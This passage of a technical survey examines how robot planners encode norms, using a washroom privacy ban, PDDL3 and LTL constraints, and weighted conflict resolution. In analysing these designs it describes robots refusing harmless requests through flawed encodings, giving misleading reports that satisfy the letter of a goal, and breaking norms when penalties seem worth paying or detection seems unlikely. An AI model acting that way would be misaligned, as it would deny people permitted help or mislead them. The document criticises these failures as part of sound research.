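| N, has made a noise | false | true | true | true |
| T, has taken a picture | false | false | true | true |
| R, has reported | false | false | false | true |
| W, in the washroom | false | false | false | false |

The norm holds in every column because W is false throughout. This assignment is the only one of the 33.5 million that satisfies every constraint. With one or two steps, no assignment satisfies them all, even in the corridor.

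If the robot starts in the washroom, the only change to the initial state is that W₀ is true instead of false. None of the three actions moves the robot, so the frame axiom for W makes W₁, W₂ and W₃ true as well. The same reasoning back from R₃ still makes T₂ true. But the norm for state 2, ¬(W₂ ∧ T₂), forbids W₂ and T₂ from both being true, so no assignment satisfies all the constraints.

The contradiction appears in state 2, after the noise and one action before the plan ends. The solver checks all the states together, so the planner finds the contradiction before the robot acts. A longer plan would not help, because without a movement action the robot could only wait or repeat itself. Jackson and colleagues do not state how many steps their planner tried before it stopped.

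### What passes between the goal manager and the planner

In a working robot, software generates the formula. DIARC's goal manager collects the planning problem from the rest of the robot's software and sends it to the planner over a web interface. The problem includes five kinds of information, which change at different rates.

When a component starts, the goal manager passes its actions to the planner, along with their parameters, preconditions and effects. When the component stops, the goal manager removes those actions. If the camera software crashed, for example, "take-picture" would disappear from the planner's list.

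Every precondition and effect of an action automatically becomes a predicate. The goal manager adds "in(?context)" at startup to record where the robot is. Other predicates come from what Jackson and colleagues call consultants, components that each hold the robot's knowledge of a particular kind of thing. A vision consultant might supply "red(x)" and "ball(x)", and later learn "blue(x)". Because the available predicates can change, the goal manager queries the consultants just before making each new plan and deletes any predicates that no consultant handles any more. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss what happens to a norm that depends on a deleted predicate, which would refer to something that no longer exists.

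Objects include the places the robot can recognise, which the goal manager sends once at startup. The consultants supply the other objects before each plan, because the robot may have found new ones or ruled out ones it had misperceived.

Initial conditions are new for every plan, and the important one is the robot's location. Jackson and colleagues chose not to send the planner all the other information the consultants hold, because most of it would be irrelevant to any given goal and some of it is uncertain. They built a way to query specific objects but left its use to future work. In their example, a planner working on a cooking task would query the location of a cutting board.

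The goal is a predicate that should become true, such as "did-grasp(object1)". The goal manager sends the goal, then starts the planner and waits for either a plan or an unsatisfiable core. The result stays available until the next request, so a dialogue component could consult it more than once without planning again.

Norms are not among the five. Human operators write them in advance, along with the contexts in which they apply. The planner also has an interface through which other components could add norms while the robot is running, for instance if one could learn them.

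### The test

Jackson and colleagues used a Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled robot, in their test. To avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, they recorded laser scans of the building beforehand and played them back. The place-recognition component labelled the scans as corridor, lab, washroom or study room. As in the worked example, the planner found a plan everywhere except in the washroom.

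DIARC could not yet run the plans because nobody had written the software that turns a plan into a DIARC action script. Jackson and colleagues do not report planning times or compare the planner with other methods. Jackson's doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022), describes the same system and test, and still lists execution and spoken refusals as future work.

The test shows that the parts work together, because a label from a laser scan reached the planner as a fact and changed its answer. It is weaker evidence for checking norms at every step. A program that deleted "take-picture" from the list of actions whenever the robot was in the washroom, then planned with the rest, would also have found a plan in three rooms and none in the fourth. It could not have named the norm as the reason, but its decisions would have been the same. Its decisions would differ for a plan that moves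 between rooms, because the shortened list depends only on where the robot starts. None of the test plans moved between rooms, and several problems with the encoding appear only in plans that do.

### A picture that stays taken

The washroom norm is meant to forbid taking a picture in the washroom, but the constraint rules out being in the washroom after having taken a picture. No action makes "did-takepicture" false again.

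Suppose the robot can also drive between rooms, and someone in the corridor asks it to report who is there and then wait in the washroom for the plumber. The robot can do this without photographing anyone in the washroom. But every plan for the request includes a picture and ends in the washroom, so the final state breaks the constraint. The planner would find no plan, and its core would look just like the one in the test. The robot would refuse a harmless request on privacy grounds.

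Mantenoglou and colleagues describe another way of enforcing "always" that makes the mistake easy to see. They translate each constraint into extra preconditions on the actions instead of adding it to a formula. For every action, they work out the weakest condition that must hold beforehand for the constraint to hold afterwards. Taking a picture makes T true and leaves W unchanged, so the washroom norm gives that action the precondition "not in the washroom", as its author intended. Driving to the washroom makes W true and leaves T unchanged, so that action gets the precondition "has never taken a picture", which nobody would have written on purpose.

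How far back "never" goes depends on the initial conditions. If the goal manager leaves out what the robot did under earlier plans, each plan starts with a clean record and the problem stays within a single plan. If it includes past actions, a robot that photographed the corridor this morning and was later pushed into the washroom starts in a state that already breaks the norm. The method of Mantenoglou and colleagues immediately classifies such a planning problem as unsolvable, because no later action can satisfy an "always" constraint that was false at the start. The robot would then have no permissible plan, even for leaving the washroom. It would also still have "did-reportoccupants" on record from the corridor, so a new command to report occupants would count as done before the robot had moved. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss whether past actions carry over, and their test could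 not have shown the difference because the robot performed no actions that could carry over.

The constraint can also be too weak. Suppose one action has the robot film while it drives out of the washroom. Before the action, the robot is in the washroom and has filmed nothing. Afterwards, it has filmed the washroom but is in the corridor. Being in the washroom and having filmed are never true in the same state, so a ban on filming there, written in the same way, would allow the plan.

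Both errors arise because the norm refers to the record of an act instead of the act. The record has to last because the robot needs a picture to report, but the norm concerns only the moment when the robot takes it. The solver's formula already has a variable for that moment, so the planner could apply the constraint ¬(Wₖ ∧ pictureₖ) at every step k. This would let the robot wait for the plumber, and a similar constraint on filming would rule out the plan in which the robot films on its way out.

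PDDL3 can't express a ban on taking pictures in the washroom, because its constraints can't mention actions. A programmer could get the same behaviour by making "not in the washroom" an ordinary precondition of "take-picture". But the norm would then be listed with the physical requirements, and the planner couldn't distinguish a ban from a flat battery when explaining a failure. This is a good reason to keep norms as separate constraints, even though a precondition would be simpler.

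### A goal that names no room

The goal in the test was for the robot to have reported occupants, but it didn't specify which room's. If the robot can drive, a person in the washroom who says "report occupants" will therefore get a plan after all. The planner finds no three-step plan, so it tries four steps and returns: drive to the corridor, make a noise, take a picture, report. This plan follows the norm at every step and reaches the goal as stated, but the robot would report on the people in the corridor to someone who had asked about the washroom.

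This is arguably worse than a mistaken refusal, because the person may not notice. The problem did not arise in the test because the three actions relevant to the command did not include driving. In normal use, DIARC's components announce actions for moving around, so the problem would appear as soon as the planner had the robot's full list of actions.

Adding the room to the goal and the actions fixes this. The goal becomes "did-reportoccupants(washroom)", a report on a room requires a picture of that room, and the robot must be in a room to photograph it, so driving to the corridor no longer helps. The norm can then be that "did-takepicture(washroom)" is always false. This also removes most of the trouble with lasting records, since a picture of the corridor is now a different fact. The noise must also be tied to a room, or a noise in the corridor would satisfy the precondition for a picture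 in the lab, where nobody had heard it. These changes don't require a new planner, because DIARC's actions can already take parameters, as in "grasp(x)". However, the language components must work out that "report occupants" means the occupants of this room, even though the room isn't mentioned.

Constraints on actions also become practical once an action's name includes the room. In the language of Bonassi and colleagues, a designer could require that no action in the plan be "take-picture(washroom)". Their software enforces such a rule by deleting that action before planning begins.

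Describing actions in more detail makes the formula larger, because the solver needs a separate variable for every combination of an action with the things it applies to. Dantam and colleagues calculate the growth for an action that moves one of k objects between n locations. Each step needs on the order of kn² variables if the action specifies both the old and new locations, but only on the order of kn if it specifies just the new one. For 10 objects and 40 locations, that is about 16,000 variables compared with 400. The way someone writes the actions can therefore affect the planner's speed more than the norms do.

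### Obligations that apply at every step

The formula for obligations suits conditions that a robot must maintain. For example, if a robot must keep its warning light on in the laboratory, the formula rules out any step at which the robot is there with the light off.

Many obligations instead require a robot to do something once. Suppose a robot must announce itself in the washroom. If x is the fact "did-announce", it must already be true in the first state in which the robot is in the washroom, so the robot has to announce itself before entering. If someone switches the robot on inside the washroom, it violates the norm in the initial state and has no valid plan for any goal, including making the announcement. "Did-announce" also stays true after one announcement, so if the plan takes the robot out and back in an hour later, when other people are inside, it can enter in silence.

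Using the action instead of the record worked for the ban, but it makes the problem worse here. The robot would have to announce itself at every step it spent in the washroom. Since it can take only one action at a time, it could do nothing else there, not even leave.

PDDL3 has other constraints that come closer. Mantenoglou and colleagues define "sometime-after" so that whenever one condition holds, another must hold then or later. A robot in the washroom would have to announce itself eventually, but with no deadline, and because the record of the announcement lasts, it still wouldn't have to do so again on later visits. Bonassi and colleagues add a constraint called "always-next", which requires one action to come immediately after another. A designer could require "announce" to directly follow every "go-to(washroom)". This covers each visit separately because it applies to the robot's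 actions rather than its record. It doesn't cover a robot that someone switches on inside the washroom, because that robot never performed the action of going there.

### Permissions and exceptions

A permission adds no constraint to the formula, which causes trouble when someone issues the permission as an exception to a ban.

Suppose the washroom is closed for repairs and the building manager allows the robot to photograph a leak. The norm "if the washroom is closed, taking a picture is permitted" would add nothing to the planner's formula, so the ban would remain and the robot would refuse. Whoever maintains the norms has to change the ban's context from "in the washroom" to "in the washroom, and the washroom is not closed". Each further exception makes the context longer and the norm harder to read and check.

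A longer context also depends on more facts, and the goal manager normally sends only the robot's location. PDDL treats any missing fact as false. If nobody tells the planner that the washroom is closed, the ban applies and the robot refuses to photograph the leak, which is inconvenient but harmless. But the context could just as naturally be written as "in the washroom, and the washroom is open". Without that information, "open" would count as false, the ban would not apply, and the planner would approve a picture even if the washroom were full of people.

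## Norms with deadlines, norms that conflict, and the duty to repair

An "always" constraint tests each state of a plan separately, so it cannot compare one state with another. But many everyday norms depend on the order of events. A robot should ask before it borrows a cup, return the cup before it leaves, and apologise after it bumps into someone.

### Before, after and until

Temporal logic is a formal language for conditions over time. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, a common version that dates from 1977, adds four operators to ordinary logic: X ("at the next step"), F ("now or at some later step"), G ("at every step from now on") and U ("until"). The norm about apologising becomes

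G(bump → F apologise)

which means that at every step, if the robot bumps into someone, it apologises then or later.

LTL lets an author combine these operators freely. PDDL3 instead has a fixed list of patterns, three of which suit the cup and the apology:

```
(sometime-before (holding cup) (did-ask cup))
(sometime-after (did-bump guest) (did-apologise guest))
(always-within 2 (did-bump guest) (did-apologise guest))
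```

The first constraint lets the robot hold the cup only if it has asked in an earlier state. Mantenoglou and colleagues define "earlier" strictly, so if the robot is already holding the cup when the plan begins, there is no earlier state and the constraint rules out every plan. The second constraint requires an apology but sets no deadline, and the third sets a deadline of two steps. According to Planning.wiki, an online guide to the language, the number in the related operator "within" counts steps in ordinary plans and points in time in plans whose actions have durations.

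Another pattern, "at-most-once", would suit a rule against repeatedly entering a sleeping child's room. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models as planners under such constraints, defines it as allowing a condition to hold for at most one unbroken stretch. The robot could stay in the room for several steps but couldn't re-enter after leaving.

A planner can detect a violated "before" requirement earlier than a violated "after" requirement. As *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) explains, a planner can discard a partial plan as soon as the robot holds the cup without having asked. If an apology is missing, the planner has to wait for the finished plan before rejecting it, because the apology may still come.

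Returning the cup is harder to express. The constraint "sometime-before (outside) (did-return cup)" would also apply to a robot that had borrowed nothing, which would have to borrow a cup and return it before it could go out. In LTL, the norm is

G(borrow → (¬leave U return))

so that once the robot borrows the cup, it may not leave until it has returned it. PDDL3 has no "until". An engineer can get a similar result by adding a fact, "owes(cup)", which borrowing makes true and returning makes false. The norm is then that the robot is never outside while it owes a cup. "Always" can express this because the new fact carries the relevant history into each state.

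### Norms that start, end and allow repair

Sofia Panagiotidi and Javier Vázquez-Salceda built a planner that keeps such records for every norm. They first described it in 2011, in *Norm-Aware Planning*, and Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, developed it further. Each norm applies to a role, such as "citizen", and has up to five other parts. The thesis illustrates them with a traffic rule, and the cup norm fits the same form:

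| Part | Traffic rule | Borrowed cup |
|---|---|---|
| Activation: when the norm starts to apply | someone starts driving | the robot borrows the cup |
| Maintenance: what must hold meanwhile | the driver has not crossed a red light | the robot has not left |
| Discharge: when the norm expires | the driver stops driving | the cup is back |
| Repair: what makes up for a violation | the driver pays a fine of 100 | the robot brings the cup back and tells its owner |
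| Timeout: how long the repair may take | 50 units of time | 20 steps |

The planner separates a norm from its instances. If the robot borrows two cups, it has two obligations, and returning one cup discharges only one. An acceptable plan must reach the goal and leave no obligation open. It may violate a norm on the way, provided it includes the repair.

Panagiotidi tested this in simulation with a courier on a motorbike who delivers two pizzas in the Eixample district of Barcelona. Three norms apply: don't drive the wrong way down a street, deliver on time, and keep to the speed limit. Each traffic offence carries a fine of 30, and a late delivery adds 10 penalty points. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest weighted total of time, fines and penalty points. With deadlines of 35 and 29 minutes, it found a route that broke no norm. With deadlines of 10 and 7 minutes, it selected a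 plan in which the courier speeds and still delivers late. When Panagiotidi raised the weight on time from 8 to 13 and changed nothing else, the courier also drove the wrong way down a street.

The first version expressed the norms in temporal logic and used a different planner, TLPLAN, because PDDL3 lacks "until". Some runs took up to five minutes and others did not finish. The second version used ordinary facts and rules to track whether each norm was active or in breach, much like "owes(cup)". It produced the same plans in about one to five seconds. It also treated repairs as norms, so failing to pay a fine can trigger a further penalty.

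The repair condition can determine whether a robot refuses a goal. Suppose the repair for taking a picture in the washroom is to delete it. The planner could then return a plan to make a noise, take the picture, report the occupants and delete the picture. The people in the washroom would hardly regard that as keeping the privacy norm. In the first version, a designer can prevent this by giving the norm a repair condition that is never true, which is how Panagiotidi represents obligations that have no repair. The planner then has to reject any plan that violates the norm.

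### Which norms outrank the request

A designer also has to decide whether a norm outranks the goal a person gives the robot. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, distinguish two classes of norms. A "dont-disturb" constraint overrides the goal, and the goal overrides a "restore" constraint.

One of their examples is a software agent that is ordered to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. A dont-disturb constraint would forbid it to delete any file that has no backup on tape, and if that left no way to free enough space, the agent should refuse the order. A restore constraint makes the agent tidy up after itself, so if it has to decompress old mail to search it, it should compress the files again afterwards. But if the order itself requires a file to stay decompressed, the agent should obey the order.

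A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true at the start stays true after each action. This is weaker than "always", because the robot is responsible only for violations it adds. The robot that had photographed a corridor before someone pushed it into the washroom could leave under dont-disturb, but not under "always".

Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards from the goal and adds actions that achieve what is still missing. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would cause a violation. Deleting a paper, for example, violates the backup rule if the paper is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

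- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm, and the planner may add it. This doesn't apply to the paper, which still exists.
- **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a condition, which the planner can prevent. A robot that would break a vase by moving the table it stands on can take the vase off first. Deletion has no such condition.
- **Evade.** The planner can make the effect harmless by adding another step. Here it copies the paper to tape before deleting it.
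- **Refuse.** If nothing else works, the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

"Refuse" here means rejecting a single action. The agent should refuse the person's whole request only if no safe plan remains. Because the planner tries the other responses first, it can find a harmless way to carry out an order that at first seems to require harm.

The planner handles restore constraints after it has found a safe plan for the goal. It then adds steps to clean up and abandons any cleanup it can't achieve. This can go wrong if the first phase chooses a method that leaves a permanent mess when another method would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they suggest that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

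Weld and Etzioni also point out that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because a robot always has at least one permissible option: doing nothing, which adds no violation. A dilemma therefore requires a norm that the robot would break by doing nothing. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from which their paper takes its title, includes such a norm, since it forbids a robot from allowing a human to come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni only sketch how to include this duty, and they warn that a robot might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

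### When every option breaks a norm

The robot blocking a fire exit faced a norm conflict as defined in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), where two things are each obligatory but not possible together. In standard logics of obligation, one such conflict makes everything obligatory. By contrast, a planner that treats all norms as strict constraints finds no plan for any goal in such a conflict, and even waiting is forbidden.

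Some apparent conflicts come from a change of rules. A building manager who allows a picture of a leak in a closed washroom is making an exception to the ban. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) developed a logic for norms that change as people add exceptions or change their minds, and proved that it resolves the conflicts these changes create. A robot should check for such an exception before weighing one norm against another.

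In an example of a real conflict, a pipe leaks at night while three people are asleep in a flat. The household robot has a duty to prevent damage to the floor, must not enter an occupied bedroom without permission, and must not wake anyone. The household ranks the norms in that order and sets penalties of 50 for damage to the floor, 10 for entering an occupied bedroom and 4 for each person woken. The robot could quietly fetch the mop from the bedroom where the lodger is asleep, or use its only other tool, a wet vacuum loud enough to wake all three people.

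| Option | Floor damaged | Bedroom entered | People woken | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | yes | no | 0 | 50 |
| Fetch the mop | no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| Use the vacuum | no | no | 3 | 12 |

A planner that ranks norms strictly compares the options on the most important norm first and moves to the next norm only to break a tie. It rules out doing nothing because of the floor, then rules out the mop because of the bedroom, and chooses the vacuum. A planner that uses the weighted sum chooses the mop. A planner that only counted broken norms could not choose, because each option breaks one.

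The ranking is easier to set up, because people only have to say which norm matters more. But a robot using it would choose the vacuum even if the noise woke three hundred people. The weighted sum accounts for the number of people, but it depends on weights that nobody knows precisely. If waking someone had a weight of 3 instead of 4, the total for the vacuum would be 9 and the robot would choose it. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest combining the two methods by ranking classes of norms and weighting the norms within each class.

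The robot could also let a person decide. In the flat, this means waking the lodger to ask for the mop, at a cost of 4. Both methods rank this above the other options if the lodger agrees. If the lodger refuses, the robot can use the vacuum, which would have woken the lodger anyway. Asking also lets the lodger, whose privacy is at stake, waive it. But asking works only if the lodger answers before the water damages the floor, so the robot still needs a rule for choosing by itself.

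### Suspending a norm for as short a time as possible

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method searches for the course of action that violates norms least, counting both the weight of each violated norm and how long the violation lasts. They write norms in LTL and plan in a Markov decision process, a model in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. At every step, the robot chooses an action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm for one step adds its weight, multiplied by 0.99 for every step that has already passed, to a total. The robot chooses the policy with the lowest expected total.

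The method was tested on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people who are already speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200), and not to injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000).

In the first of four scenarios, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it can't fully satisfy because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot cleans for as long as it can and suspends the norm while it recharges. A method that only maximised the chance of perfect compliance would have no basis for choosing a policy, because every policy would score zero.

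In the second, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, compared with 200 for vacuuming the puddle, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room, the robot cleans it in the meantime.

The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which would damage the robot and injure the person. The person has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step, so ignoring the glass for even one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot vacuums up the glass at a cost of 200.

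In the fourth, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. There is an 80% chance that the call will still be going when the robot arrives, so interrupting it has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor permanently after the warning costs 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The sum, 103.96, is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

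Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the behaviour reasonable in all four scenarios, but the last result depends heavily on the discount. If they had used 0.995 instead of 0.99 and changed nothing else, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would have been 200, and vacuuming it up would have had a lower penalty than giving the warning. They acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

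The method also needs much more computation as norms are added, because each norm doubles the number of combinations of "keep" and "suspend" at every step. Four norms give 16 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Someone must also supply the weights, although a related paper by Kasenberg and Scheutz, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, presents an algorithm that infers them from observed behaviour. This approach assumes that the behaviour is worth copying.

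### The same norm as a cost or a ban

*Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) compares two ways of giving a robot the same norm. A simulated robot patrols the edge of a warehouse and should avoid entering a square a person occupies. As a soft constraint, the norm penalizes any route through an occupied square. As a hard constraint, it removes moves into occupied squares from the robot's options.

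With the soft constraint, the robot's behaviour depends on the layout of the warehouse. In a scene that Jones and Wray designed to be easy, the robot avoided people if the penalty for not doing so was above 4. In another, where avoiding people made the patrol much longer, the penalty had to be above 8. A robot with a penalty of 6 would therefore avoid people in the first scene and move through their space in the second.

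They think this is sensible for a courtesy, which should give way when it becomes too burdensome. The same flexibility would be alarming in a norm against injury, since it would justify hurting someone to avoid a long enough detour. A hard constraint avoids that, but it would leave the robot with no patrol if people blocked every route. The robot would then have to decline the task or relax it, for example by covering less of the edge.

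### Norms for sale

If a robot can make up for a violation by accepting a penalty, it will break the norm whenever the task is valuable enough. Panagiotidi's courier did this when the weight on time went up. Tomic and colleagues report a general consensus that agents in open systems may decide to break a norm if they would be better off accepting the penalty. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues treat the possibility of violation as an advantage, because norms then don't constrain autonomous agents too tightly.

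Panagiotidi mentions a further option that strengthens the objection. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will discover a violation, the planner could halve the cost it assigns to the repair. She notes that this depends on the agent's own morals. A robot that planned this way would respect people's privacy less when they were less likely to notice.

The usual reply is that absolute norms give no answer when they conflict. The robot at the fire exit and the robot with the leaking pipe both have to break a norm, and they need a way to decide which one. This is a good argument for comparing norms with one another in a dilemma, but not for comparing them with the value of a task the robot could decline. In the washroom, the robot can keep every norm by refusing, so it doesn't need to work out how much the report is worth.

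A designer can therefore reserve weights or a ranking for cases where every option, including refusal, breaks a norm. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints already prevent a request from outweighing a serious norm, and a designer could add a ranking for dilemmas. Breaking a minor courtesy can still carry a finite penalty, as in the warehouse example.

This separation fails if the task counts as a norm. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulation, the cleaning norm is the robot's job, and it competes with the other norms through its weight. If every order created such an obligation, an important enough order could outweigh the privacy of the people in the washroom. To prevent this, an order should give the robot only a goal, which it is free to decline. Once the robot has agreed, the person may be relying on it, so it should weigh its promise along with its other norms.

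## Judging a plan by its harms and its purposes

A robot can follow every norm on its list and still cause serious harm. Putting down a crate is harmless almost anywhere, but on a railway track it may cause the next train to crash. Someone could add a norm about crates on tracks, but only if they foresaw the problem. A list of forbidden steps also leaves out purposes, so a robot that relies on it can't distinguish a harm it uses to reach its goal from a side effect.

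Moral philosophers usually apply their principles about consequences and purposes to single acts. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel rewrote six of these principles for whole plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), and a journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, followed in 2020. They judge the whole plan because a robot that had to maximise good results at every step could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain, so it couldn't lift a floorboard to reach a leaking pipe.

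### Values, outside events and omitted steps

Lindner and colleagues start with an ordinary planning problem and give every action and every fact a number, its utility. Negative means morally bad, zero means neutral and positive means good. An action's utility can differ from those of its effects, because in some moral theories an act's value is separate from that of its results. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of all the facts true in it.

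The problem also includes events outside the robot's control, such as the arrival of a train. Each event is scheduled for fixed times and occurs at those times if its precondition holds. If the robot's plan ends before the last event, the method adds empty actions until that event is over, so that the final state includes delayed consequences.

To find out whether the robot is responsible for a harm, the method simulates the plan with some of the robot's actions left out. Leaving out an action often makes a later one impossible. For example, the washroom robot can't report if it hasn't taken a picture. The simulation skips the impossible action and continues, so every shortened version of the plan has a final state to compare.

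### Six principles for plans

Let the plan be a₁, …, aₙ, let sₙ be its final state, and let u be the utility. The plan is permissible under each principle if it meets these conditions:

- **Deontological.** No action is bad in itself: u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i.
- **Utilitarian.** The robot could not have reached a better state: u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.
- **Do-no-harm.** Any bad fact that is true in sₙ would still be true at the end if the robot left out any subset of its actions.
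- **Asimovian.** Any bad fact that is true in sₙ would still be true at the end of every other course of action open to the robot.
- **Do-no-instrumental-harm.** No bad fact that is true in sₙ is a means to any part of the goal.
- **Double effect.** The plan satisfies the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and u(sₙ) > 0.

Suppose a plan achieves part of the goal. A fact is a means to that part if the same plan would fail to achieve it when some of the robot's actions no longer had that fact as an effect. In the washroom, the picture is a means because the robot could not report if taking a picture no longer produced one. If the noise also disturbs people, and no later step depends on the disturbance, then the disturbance is a side effect because the robot could still report without it.

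The Asimovian principle, named after the First Law of Robotics, is stricter than do-no-harm. It rules out a plan if any alternative would avoid a harm, while do-no-harm considers only the alternative of leaving out actions. Every plan that passes the Asimovian test therefore also passes do-no-harm.

Do-no-harm always permits a robot to do nothing, because an empty plan has no actions to leave out, so the robot can refuse any request. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints also always permit doing nothing. Under the Asimovian and utilitarian principles, however, refusing can be wrong.

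### The switch and the footbridge

Lindner and colleagues tested the definitions on two well-known thought experiments. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley, which kills him.

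The survival of the five people has a value of 5, and their deaths have a value of −5. The one man's survival has a value of 1, and his death has a value of −1. Pulling the lever has a value of 0, and pushing the man has a value of −1. The goal is for the five to survive. In both the lever case and the pushing case, the final state has a value of 5 − 1 = 4 if the agent acts and 1 − 5 = −4 if it doesn't.

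| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Utilitarian | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
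| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |

Doing nothing doesn't achieve the goal, but it belongs in the table because a robot that refuses the goal does nothing. Doing nothing fails the double-effect test because the final state has a negative value.

Pushing the man fails the same test for two reasons. The act is bad in itself, and his death is a means of saving the five, because the trolley would carry on and kill them if the push didn't leave him dead on the track. The designers decided in advance that pushing is bad, whereas the program derived the role of the man's death from the model.

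The Asimovian principle makes both cases dilemmas, because whatever the agent does, someone dies whom it could have saved.

### The cost of checking a finished plan

To apply the deontological principle, a program reads through the plan once and looks up the value of each action. This takes polynomial time, so in practice the program can handle long plans.

Do-no-harm is much harder to check, because a harm can have several sufficient causes. If a robot turns on two heaters, and either alone would dry out a plant, omitting one heater makes no difference, so the program must omit both to detect the harm. Comparing the plan with doing nothing can also miss a harm. Suppose the plant is dry at the start, and the robot waters it and then turns on a heater that dries it out again. The plant would also be dry if the robot had done nothing, so the program has to test the version that keeps the watering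 and omits the heater to establish that the robot could have avoided the harm.

The program may therefore have to try every subset of the plan's actions. A plan with three actions has 8 subsets, and each additional action doubles the number. A plan with 22 actions has 4,194,304 subsets.

A program can reject a plan once it finds a single omission that removes the harm, and it can verify that omission quickly by simulation. To approve the plan, it must establish that no such omission exists. Problems of this type belong to a class called co-NP. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking do-no-harm is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Their proof turns a logical formula into a plan. Each early action makes one variable true, and leaving the action out keeps that variable false. The harm can disappear only if the resulting values satisfy the formula. A fast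 method for checking every plan could therefore also quickly decide whether any given formula has a solution, and no fast method for that is known.

Checking a plan against the do-no-instrumental-harm or double-effect principle is co-NP-complete too, because the program has to try deleting a harmful effect from different subsets of actions. If a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible, the program must delete "the room is lit" from both actions to show that the light is a means. But deleting an effect everywhere can hide its role. If the robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting the effects of both presses leaves the lamp's final state the same, while deleting the effect of only one changes it.

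Checking a plan against the utilitarian or Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, because the program has to consider everything the robot could have done instead. The proof for the utilitarian principle adds two buttons to an arbitrary planning problem. The robot can press the first at any time for one point. The second gives another point but works only once the robot has reached the original goal. Pressing the first button and stopping is the best course only if the original goal is unreachable, so checking even this one-step plan can require solving an entire planning problem.

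### Searching for a permissible plan

A robot needs to find a permissible plan as well as check whether a given plan is permissible. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) built a planner for the do-no-harm principle and tested it on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In this version, the player can kill a cat by walking onto its square or pushing a crate onto it, and a train crashes if a crate is on its track.

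The planner uses A*, a search method that first explores the partial plans with the lowest estimated total score. Benninger added a penalty for every harm that the robot could have avoided by leaving out part of the plan. The planner can't discard a partial plan just because it causes harm, since a later action might undo that harm.

On four small puzzles, ordinary A* found plans of 8, 7, 5 and 5 steps, each of which caused an avoidable train crash or killed the cat when this could have been avoided. The moral planners' shortest permissible plans had 10, 9, 22 and 22 steps. In the last puzzle, a train crash was unavoidable, so every state contained a bad fact and the planner had to work out repeatedly whether the robot was to blame. Three of the five moral planners ran out of time after an hour. The other two took between 12 and 15 minutes, while ordinary A* took a few thousandths of a second.

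One of the two successful versions of the program ignored morality during the search and checked only complete plans. It did well because bad plans were easy to reject. In most of them, the cat would have lived if the robot had done nothing, and the program checked that case first. Only the plan it finally accepted required the full check of about four million variants. The other successful version counted every bad fact during the search, regardless of who caused it, and assessed blame only in the final check.

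Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, avoid subsets by using a simpler definition of causing harm. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact is true at the end and one of the plan's actions had it as an effect. Their program adds a marker for each possible harm. An action switches the marker on when it produces the harm and off when it removes the harm. The modified goal requires that each harm be absent or its marker be off. Any ordinary planner can handle the modified problem, and if the problem has no solution, no permissible plan exists.

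For the deontological principle, the same program deletes all bad actions before planning. For the utilitarian principle, it goes through combinations of facts, from most to least valuable, until it finds one that the robot can reach. With 20 facts, there are more than a million combinations. If the best reachable state doesn't include the goal, the program classifies the request as impermissible. A robot could therefore refuse to fetch a cup because it could reach a more valuable state by doing something else.

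### Harm that the robot later undoes

All six principles except the deontological one depend on the final state, so they permit a robot to cause harm if it repairs the damage before the plan ends. For example, if the only bad fact in the washroom is that a picture of the occupants exists, the do-no-harm principle permits the robot to take the picture and delete it after reporting.

Lindner and colleagues suggest adding facts that become true when a harm occurs and never become false again. DIARC's "did-takepicture" is already such a fact. If that fact counts as bad in the washroom, deleting the picture no longer helps, because the fact stays true and the robot could have kept it false by not taking a picture.

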